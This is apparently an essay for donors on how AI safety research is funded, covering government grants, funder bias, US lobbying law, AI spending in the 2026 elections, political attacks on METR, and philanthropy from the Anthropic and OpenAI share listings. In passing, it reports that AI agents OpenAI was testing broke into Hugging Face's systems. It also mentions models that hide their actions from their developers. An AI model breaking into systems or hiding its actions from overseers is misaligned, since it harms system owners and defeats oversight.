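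The American change was sharper in tone. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new tasks include assessing foreign rivals' systems and resisting foreign rules the administration considers burdensome.

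The change had already affected outside researchers. Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (2025) reported that officials had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from a new cooperative agreement for members of the American institute's research consortium. The agreement also asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A researcher could still study fairness with other money, but no longer with the institute as a partner.

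These changes mattered most to people who study bias, fairness or misinformation. Despite its new name, the British institute went on to fund research on catastrophic risks, launching the Alignment Project five months after the name change.

### What the Alignment Project offers

The £27 million Alignment Project gives researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can also provide computing resources and advice from the institute's scientists. Experts reviewed the applications for its first round of 60 projects.

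The computing resources that come with government money may matter as much as the cash. A mathematician with an idea for supervising a model more capable than its human overseers can write a proof at little cost, but testing the idea may require training several models. Few university departments can pay for that, and the obvious alternative is to ask an AI company.

The fund also gives researchers some distance from the companies that contribute to it. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and OpenAI states that the money does not influence which projects the fund selects. The claim is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI joined in February 2026, after the institute had set its research priorities and reviewers had assessed the proposals. In later rounds the organisers will know who their sponsors are when they write the call, and they could favour topics that sponsors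 like even if nobody at OpenAI sees the applications.

A private foundation could copy most of this, but it could not offer access to classified information. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which details are both correct and secret. Governments can also put researchers in touch with the officials who will use their findings, which may help the researchers choose more useful questions. But people who work with classified material usually need permission to publish anything that touches on it. This gives the government a legal veto over those findings that an ordinary grant would not.

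### Do recipients stop criticising the government?

Studies of charities' political activity do not support the view, common among people who distrust government money, that recipients will avoid criticizing the government. These studies are the most direct tests of that view.

Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, found in two datasets that government money was associated with more political activity or made no difference. One dataset was a national survey of American religious congregations, which covered their funding and political activities such as lobbying, demonstrating and registering voters. The other tracked nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul over several years, so the researchers could compare an organisation's funding with its later behaviour.

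Lu's meta-analysis, *Organizational Antecedents of Nonprofit Engagement in Policy Advocacy* (2018), combined the statistics of many earlier studies and reached a similar result. On average, nonprofits with government funding did slightly more advocacy than others.

This might be because groups that work with the government know whom to call and have a direct interest in the budget. But that limits what the studies can prove about independence. A homeless shelter that lobbies the city for more beds counts as politically active even if it never mentions that the city's own shelters are unsafe. Similarly, an AI safety group could campaign for a larger AI Security Institute and keep quiet about a flaw in the institute's tests.

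Neither study can fully separate the effect of government money from selection, because officials may give money to groups that are already large, well connected and vocal. Both studies also describe American charities before 2025, when a group that criticised an official had less reason to expect the government to search its grant application for forbidden words.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) examines how scientists responded to a political attack on their research. In 2003 members of Congress questioned a list of NIH grants, many of them for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. NIH defended the grants. Kempner later interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed 82. About half reported that they now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics.

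Her sample consists of people whom politicians had singled out, and she relied on what they told her, so the proportions would probably be lower among scientists in general. But the result fits the charity studies better than it may seem to, because a researcher can remain outspoken, sign petitions and give evidence to a legislature while quietly deciding not to propose another study on a subject that caused trouble.

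### How much can a funder change the research itself?

Replacing public money with private money also changes research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina and co-authors, 2023) linked grant records from 22 American universities to researchers' publications, patents and later careers. It compared affected researchers before and after sudden, large and temporary cuts in federal funding for narrow fields. Because the cuts were unrelated to any one scientist's performance, the comparison gives fairly good evidence about cause.

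After a cut in federal funding, researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but produced more patents. The papers they no longer published tended to be better and more basic, while the additional patents tended to be of lower quality and more often belonged to private firms. Private money replaced part of the lost funding, and the work moved towards results that a company could own.

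Independent AI safety groups would not necessarily follow the same path, because most of their private money comes from philanthropists who do not want patents. They might instead work more on whichever risks a few large donors find most convincing.

Medical research gives a measure of how strongly a funder with a lot of money at stake can influence findings. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

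On the usual checks for bias, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The difference must therefore come partly from practices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

AI evaluators similarly choose which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to bring them out, and when to stop. An evaluator who gives a model one attempt at each hacking task will find less danger than one who gives it fifty attempts and better tools, and both could report their results honestly.

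The Cochrane figures are a better guide to company money than to government money, because a drug manufacturer profits directly when its product passes a trial, while a ministry gains little from any particular theorem about alignment. But a government has a stake in some findings. It may have invited an AI company to build data centres, bought its models for the civil service or tied its own reputation to a testing institute. Britain signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, so a report that embarrassed either company might also embarrass ministers.

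### What this means for a small safety group

Most of these studies cover large populations of churches, charities and university scientists, whereas AI safety has a few dozen well-known groups that often deal with the same officials. The share of a group's income that comes from one funder is likely to matter more than whether that funder is a government. A university that loses one grant has hundreds of others, but a ten-person institute that gets 60% of its income from one ministry could close if it lost that money, and its staff will know that when they decide how to word a critical report. The pressure is much weaker if the ministry supplies 5%, as a small contract might.

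The political risk also depends on the subject of the research. Alignment theory carries little, because few politicians have views on how one model should supervise another. Research on election manipulation or biased models is much riskier, and OMB's list of wasteful grants already includes AI tools for what it calls social media censorship. Groups that evaluate the government's use of AI would have the clearest conflict of interest if they took government money, because they would be evaluating their funder.

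A suppressed finding is easier to detect than a study that nobody proposed. Suppression happens after someone has made the finding, so there may be a draft, an email or a colleague who remembers it. A donor can also read a group's contracts to see whether the government has a right to block publication. If a researcher never proposes a study because the agency seems unlikely to like it, there is no document to find. The best an outsider can do is compare what a group studied before and after it took the money, and ask its staff which projects they decided not to propose.

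## Why avoid groups involved in politics, and where is the line?

A donor can check a group's accounts for government money, but political involvement is harder to identify. Safety researchers do at least five things that someone might call political, and American tax law treats these activities very differently from one another.

| Activity | Example | Public charity | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
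| Publishing policy-relevant findings | A report that a model can help an amateur hack a power company | No limit | No limit |
| Advising officials | Explaining to a Senate committee, at its written request, how to test models for deception | No limit | No limit |
| Public advocacy | An article in favour of compulsory outside testing that mentions no bill | No limit | No limit |
| Lobbying | Asking a senator to vote for a bill on outside testing | Allowed up to a limit | Subject to a penalty tax |
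| Electioneering | An advertisement against a senator who opposed the bill | Forbidden | Forbidden |

People who object to "political" groups usually mean groups that lobby or campaign in elections, but research can affect politics just as much. If METR reported, a week before a vote on AI testing, that a new model could hide its actions from its developers, the report might sway more senators than a year of lobbying. A donor who excluded research that could affect politics in this way would have little safety research left to fund.

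### What the law allows

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, decides which groups qualify as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to these charities from their taxable income, and in return the charities may not support or oppose candidates for office. The ban covers statements as well as money, so a safety institute cannot use its newsletter to endorse a candidate who wrote an AI bill. The institute can publish every candidate's answers to the same neutral questions, and its employees can still donate and campaign as private citizens.

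Lobbying has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. A charity lobbies when it gives legislators or their staff its view of specific legislation, or urges the public to contact them about it. Pressing an agency to change a regulation does not count. For example, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. A charity could spend months urging the White House to toughen it without lobbying in the legal sense.

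A charity may even publish a study concluding that Congress should pass a particular bill, as long as the charity gives readers enough facts to judge for themselves, distributes the study to people on more than one side of the debate and does not use it to ask anyone to contact a legislator.

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, and no law says what percentage is substantial. Most public charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit is a share of what the charity spends on its work, and the share falls as spending rises. For a charity that spends $6 million a year, the calculation is:

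| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $4.5 million | 5% | $225,000 |
| All $6 million | 7.5% overall | $450,000 |

The charity may spend up to a quarter of the $450,000, or $112,500, on appeals to the public, such as an advertisement asking people to call their senators. It can spend the rest, or the whole amount, on direct contact with legislators. If it goes over the limit, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its charitable status if it overspends heavily over four years.

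A lobbying limit of $450,000 is generous for a technical research group, since it would pay for two or three experienced lobbyists. The limit is tighter for large charities because it stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

Private foundations face stricter rules. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, so in practice foundations avoid it. They can still give general support to public charities that lobby, as long as they don't earmark any of the money for lobbying. They can also fund a charity's project that includes some lobbying, up to the cost of the rest of the project. For example, if a $400,000 project includes $60,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $340,000.

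A foundation that refuses to fund any charity that lobbies therefore goes further than the law requires, though it may have good reasons for doing so.

Groups that want to do more political work than a charity may do can organise under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare organisations". They can lobby without limit and do some electioneering, as long as it is not their main activity. Their donors get no charitable deduction. A charity may have an affiliated 501(c)(4) group but may not subsidise its politics, so if the two share an office and a policy analyst, the affiliate has to pay its share of the rent and the analyst's salary. A donor with a rule against political groups would have to decide whether the rule excludes a charity with such an affiliate.

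The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sets no spending formula for campaigning. Charities may campaign to change the law if this serves their charitable purpose and does not become the reason they exist. They may support a policy that a party also favours, but not the party or its candidates. A British safety charity could spend a third of one year's budget on an AI bill if its trustees had good grounds to think this would best serve its purpose. An American charity with a $6 million budget could spend at most $450,000.

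### AI money in the 2026 elections

Investors in AI companies and supporters of AI safety both spent heavily on the November 2026 US congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, together gave $50 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) earlier reported $100 million tied to the firm, a figure that may include pledges.

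Leading the Future's first big rival was Public First, which wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor to Public First. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) group. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, formed with the support of technology workers to counter Leading the Future. It had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

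The results appear in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a news agency report published after the vote.

| Group | Position on AI | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national regulation | At least $54 million spent (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million spent, by its own count (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 candidates won |
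| Guardrails Alliance | Against candidates backed by the AI industry | $11.7 million raised by mid-October (Curi) | No published tally |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The totals are also uncertain. The two big networks' figures add up to $117 million, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats. Some of the difference may be money for other contests, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

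Curi reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Public First's own total three weeks later was higher, and late spending alone probably does not explain the gap. Curi's figure includes personal donations from researchers, including a staff member at Redwood Research, the safety laboratory. Redwood is a charity, so it cannot support candidates, but its employees can. A donor may want a research group with no political connections at all, but California, where many of these groups are based, forbids employers to stop their staff from taking part in politics.

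The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side gained much from its spending.

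Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million for public education and policy work, and stated in July that the group may not use the money to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). Like other restrictions on use, this one has limited effect, because the gift can free the group's other money for elections.

The rule did little for Anthropic's reputation either. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* presented the restriction on the first $20 million as a correction to what most people believed. News reports still described Public First's super PACs as linked to or backed by Anthropic afterward. A safety donor who gives to a political group on similar terms can expect similar coverage.

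### The case for keeping away

The most practical reason to avoid politics is that legislators of both parties then have less excuse to ignore the research. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. If METR had a sister organisation that ran advertisements against Republicans, a Republican senator could use that as an excuse to ignore METR's next report.

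This risk is growing as AI becomes a more partisan subject. The director of Guardrails Alliance told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should "boldly" take advantage of it. Some Democrats are unhappy with the group too, because it has opposed members of their party and could help elect Republicans. Hashim and Irwin (2026) predicted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future would regroup with a much more partisan plan for the 2028 elections.

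The second argument is that evaluators need access to companies, and governments increasingly influence which evaluators companies choose. Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Even without a formal ban, officials who considered an evaluator hostile to the president could discourage a company from hiring it. No one has shown that this has happened, but a group that needs access for decades will probably have to deal with several governments that disagree with one another.

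Staying out of politics may also protect a group from retaliation. Officials can't cancel a grant to a group that takes no federal money, but they could still investigate it or denounce it publicly. In September 2026 the White House shared a military account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Many AI safety donors and researchers belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A group that had campaigned against the president's allies would be an easier target for officials who share the message's hostility to the movement.

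Political giving can also drive away a group's donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff revolted. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Both had given to an openly political organisation, and people who had given money for mathematics or model testing might be quicker to leave if they were linked to an attack advertisement.

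Some supporters of AI regulation object even to advocacy that never mentions a candidate. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that a mass movement would make the policy debate worse because its founders could not control it. This is a real danger for researchers, because a movement that began with concern about losing control of AI could end up mostly opposing data centres. People might then assume that anyone who studies AI risks opposes data centres too.

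### The case against keeping away

Research does not become law on its own. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur new to the field, suggests that an organised public may be what is missing to protect safeguards from industry lobbying. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also favours a broad coalition that draws on ordinary people's anger at AI executives.

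They may be right about what the field needs, but not every research group has to provide it. METR can measure what a model does, a legislator can write a bill and a campaign group can ask voters to support it. The objection is much stronger if most large donors adopt the same exclusion, because then nobody pays the campaigners. Safety supporters spent tens of millions of dollars in 2026, which suggests that election campaigns still have funding. Money for the slower work of drafting bills and explaining them to legislators is harder to measure, and excluding all lobbying could harm that work more.

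Others worry that staying out of politics will give richer opponents more influence. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began making political donations over AI after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would not speak about AI if a rich and ruthless group was ready to punish them for speaking.

The election does not support that fear very well, though it was reasonable when Leading the Future claimed commitments of $140 million. According to each side's spending figures, Public First spent more than Leading the Future overall and almost twice as much on Bores, who still lost. Leading the Future also did not always get the policies it wanted from the candidates it helped. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

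Industry has a larger advantage after the election. NDTV Profit notes that a bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can block or weaken it more easily than supporters can pass it. If a company's lobbyist tells a committee that a testing requirement is technically impossible, the committee needs to hear from someone who knows whether that is true. A research group could answer without lobbying if the committee asked for advice in writing. But if the group's donors had forbidden all contact with legislators, the lobbyist's claim might go unchallenged.

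The most serious problem for a donor who wants to exclude political groups is that the word "political" is vague. An institute might count as political if its director signs an open letter, if it lends a policy analyst to a senator's office, or if a campaign group quotes its research in an advertisement. Staff who do not know which of these the donor would object to may avoid all of them, along with research that merely looks controversial.

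A limit on lobbying spending would be clearer than a ban on "politically active" groups, which a donor might interpret differently depending on what criticism they had read most recently. American charities report their lobbying spending on a public tax return, so a donor could fund groups that spend less than a set amount and ask for the same information about any affiliate. This would still miss unpaid work and personal connections, but the staff would know what they were allowed to do.

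### Did staying out of elections protect METR?

METR's policy on company donations does not cover politics, but as a charity METR cannot take part in elections. It still came under political attack in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and named METR as an example. Nine days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, published a long report on what it called the AI safety "blob".

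The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI evaluators with the experts who helped social media companies decide which posts to remove. It claims that a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts is using government ties, industry allies and alarm in the press to gain control of AI. Its summary criticizes METR specifically, saying that its chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.

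Neither point concerns elections, and neither shows that METR got a measurement wrong or favoured a party in its work. The RAND connection links METR to government money indirectly, and METR could avoid that kind of criticism only by refusing to work with anyone whose funders someone might object to.

Much of the report is about people outside METR. One of its main examples is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in setting AI rules. In 2021 he had suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts, such as delaying them by a week. That proposal is fair evidence about Ovadya's views but little evidence about METR, because an evaluator can control only its own conduct, not what other people in the field once wrote.

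The foundation also raises a fair concern that evaluators with deep access to AI companies could influence which systems the public gets to use, and that voters cannot remove them. This concern would apply even if no one at METR had ever expressed a political opinion.

Staying out of elections may have weakened the attack, though it did not prevent it. In July Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) had attacked Humans First, a group that opposes data centres and calls itself conservative. Townhall is a partisan conservative site, but it could cite incorporation records that listed staff of the Center for AI Safety as Humans First's initial employees. The centre had also lent the group its starting money. These facts show that the centre helped start an advocacy group, which is a stronger link to politics than anything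 in the foundation's summary about METR. They do not prove Townhall's claim of a hidden left-wing network.

Others criticised METR over its funding. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund organisations that in turn supported METR, and called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports nearly five million views for his post but does not vouch for its accuracy. Moskovitz has said that all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. If Bass is right, METR would have a conflict of interest even if it had no involvement in politics.

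### Who was behind the attacks?

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined the wider campaign on Twitter. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts attacking AI safety, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR. All nine spiked after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned with a widely read warning about AI. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably explains why METR became a target.

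He concludes that much of the campaign came from accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for them. They included Leading the Future and one of its main funders, Andreessen Horowitz. If he is right, some of the people accusing safety groups of running a well-funded influence campaign were running one themselves.

Johnston qualifies this conclusion by noting that some of the most active critics had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wingers who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. It was unclear whether several other accounts had industry links. He also accepts that the safety groups are numerous and well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

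He also chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show how large a part they played in public criticism of AI safety as a whole. Many accounts posting at once may be following a plan or reacting to the same news, and Coxon's resignation was major news. Even if the accounts were following a plan, their criticisms could be correct. Gyges's objection to METR's social ties with AI company staff, for example, is based on METR's own disclosure.

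The timing still suggests that METR attracted attention because it was about to gain influence, and staying out of politics could not have prevented that attention. The attacks did not stop METR from getting the access Amodei had promised. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work, and cited the White House accord as one of its commitments to outside evaluation. This is weak evidence that METR's reputation survived, because Anthropic had made its promise before the attacks and would have been embarrassed to withdraw it.

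The other companies' choice of auditors under the accord would be a better test. Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and a company that wanted to avoid a political argument might prefer a large commercial firm to a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. METR could lose auditing work even if no one found fault with its research.

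## Who pays instead, and to whom do they answer?

A research group that turns down one source of money has to shrink or rely more on its other donors. Suppose an institute spends $5 million a year, with $2 million from a ministry, $2 million from Coefficient Giving and $1 million from smaller donors. Coefficient Giving supplies 40% of its income. If the institute gives up the ministry's money and nobody replaces it, that share rises to 67% of a $3 million budget. If Coefficient Giving fills the gap, the staff keep their jobs, but Coefficient Giving then supplies 80% of the institute's income.

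Other donors would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving's funding. By the funder bulletin's estimates for 2025, the next three private donors gave a combined $125 million, less than a third of its total. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many good applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support.

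Refusing government money can also mean giving up the Alignment Project's unusually wide mix of backers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the philanthropic fund Halcyon Futures among its backers.

### The donor behind Redwood Research

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving itself cites more than $70 million over two years, so the $36 million may be one year's share or a separate grant.

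Redwood has depended on this donor from the start. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended four early grants totalling $9.42 million. An EA Forum entry from July 2022 lists only one other large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with nearly $1.3 million. The four grants made up about 88% of the money from the two funders. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. The early grants were unrestricted, but Redwood still needed the same donor to renew them.

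The donor also has a financial tie to one of OpenAI's main competitors. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. He and Cari Tuna own no part of OpenAI. They moved the Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, so they cannot profit personally, but the vehicle has more to give away if Anthropic does well. KSL describes the vehicle as undisclosed, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what it owns or funds. No one has shown that the tie to Anthropic affected Redwood's investigation.

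Stan overstates the position so far in concluding that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". When Forbes India valued the Anthropic stake, it was only about 2% of the couple's wealth, with about $11 billion held personally and another $10 billion in their foundation. The stake is probably worth several times more now. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their other wealth in AI.

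There are personal ties too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so some of the journalism about these ties depends on the same donor.

### What the share listings could bring

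The money expected from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings is far larger than anything the field has received. The Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the AI boom will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned giving. It also cites The Economist's estimate that the two listings could release $430 billion for charity.

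| Pool of money | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | The seven co-founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the listing valuation | Anthropic, under rules it had not published when it announced the fund |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and company matching | Perhaps $110 billion | Mostly the employees who give |
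| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion at OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 | The foundation's board |

Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares, worth $300 billion at the listing valuation, will go to public purposes. The employee figure is roughly what remains after subtracting the $187 billion in the pledge and the fund. The remainder is so large because of donation matching. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one. If an early engineer gives away $1 million in shares, the company adds $3 million, and the engineer can direct all $4 million.

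The value of the Anthropic co-founders' pledge depends on the company's share price. Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion shares for the seven co-founders, and 80% of those were worth about $113 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. That rise added about $8 billion to the pledge, roughly eight times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

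Most of the money will probably go to other causes. Giving What We Can asks people to donate a tenth of their income and has signed up more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees. It divides its giving among global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity. Even so, 1% of the co-founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion. Such pledges may not be binding, and one philanthropy adviser told Spear's that he had not yet seen hard evidence of billions going to big problems.

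Karnofsky has acknowledged the conflict of interest this creates, saying in remarks quoted by Transformer that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company from outside. METR refuses such gifts, but other evaluators may accept them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry would hesitate to "bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour groups whose work suits their employers.

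Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A rejected applicant's accusation is weak evidence, since Coefficient Giving may doubt that her campaign will work. Donors can also influence nonprofits more subtly, without acting in bad faith. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is".

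Chen raises the opposite danger, that the money could disappear. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model, Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much because safety funding would then be less valuable.

That is reasonable if shares fall because AI has stopped improving, but wrong if they fall because of a price war, or because a government shuts down one company in favour of another, which is Chen's own example. Dangerous systems would then keep advancing while the people who pay for safety research became poorer. Government funding offers some protection because taxes come from the whole economy, but a crash large enough to cause a recession would strain public budgets too.

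### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the listing, and plans to commit 5% of its shares if its stockholders approve. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, growth to $2.25 trillion would let the board raise the stake to 7%, worth about $158 billion. The board would not have to add anything, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has not said whether there is a ceiling.

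The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic says this structure lets the fund give money directly to groups of people as well as to nonprofits. But, as Wolfolds put it, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

A private foundation has less freedom than the fund. American law requires it to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, counting reasonable running costs as well as grants, so a foundation with $75 billion would have to distribute about $3.75 billion. It must also file a public tax return that lists each grant, its investments and what it pays its directors. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities, but the report could leave out an embarrassing grant, and the fund could pay out nothing for several years, without breaking these rules.

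A foundation and its insiders together also generally cannot hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. This may be one reason for choosing an LLC, because a foundation run by Anthropic's founders might have had to sell many of its shares.

Anyone who objects to the fund's decisions will have to persuade the people who control Anthropic. The co-founders own about 9% of the company but have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that this arrangement exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee, and that Daniela Amodei will sit on the nominating committee.

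The trust's members are supposed to be independent, and Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, requires its directors to consider the public as well as investors. This gives the fund more protection than it would have inside an ordinary company. But Anthropic says that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors, and that the main mechanisms of accountability push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. The trust changes who elects most of Anthropic's directors, but it doesn't give people outside the company a right to challenge a grant.

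It is unclear whether the fund will support independent safety research. Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its public-benefit work, including its own safety research, inside the company, and has named AI's effect on jobs as one issue the fund might address. If the fund did offer money to evaluators, Anthropic's own standard of financial independence would require those that assess the company to refuse it.

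The fund's ban on lobbying and political giving covers the shares it holds. Anthropic can still spend its own money on politics, and it says its gift to Public First Action is partly meant to draw attention to the debate over AI policy.

### The OpenAI Foundation as shareholder

OpenAI differs in that a charity controls the company. Taylor said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (September 2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. The OpenAI Foundation now holds 26% of the company and can appoint its board. The stake is usually valued at $130 billion, an estimate that dates from the restructuring. At the $852 billion valuation that Spear's gives for April 2026, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion.

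The foundation has filed its past tax returns as a public charity, a class with no minimum payout. It has pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, less than 1% of its $130 billion in assets. A private foundation of that size would have to distribute about $6.5 billion a year. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, which partly excuses the low payout, but that excuse will be weaker after a listing.

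As a charity, the foundation must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue it if it does not. Taylor mentions continuing work with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the restructuring. The Anthropic fund will have no comparable supervisor unless Anthropic creates one.

The foundation still has a clear conflict of interest. If it paid for a study showing that OpenAI's next model was too dangerous to sell, its OpenAI shares could lose more value than it gives away in a decade. It could also act on the study, because as OpenAI's controlling shareholder it appoints the board that decides whether to release the model. A research group considering the foundation's money would have to ask whether the foundation wants bad news early or would prefer not to pay for it.

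### Would private donors replace government money?

Economists call the fall in private donations when a charity receives a government grant "crowding out". Donors may think the charity needs their money less, or the charity may stop asking for donations.

In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that American arts and social service charities cut their fundraising after receiving government grants. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), they followed more than 8,000 charities and estimated that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government money, almost entirely because the charities reduced their fundraising.

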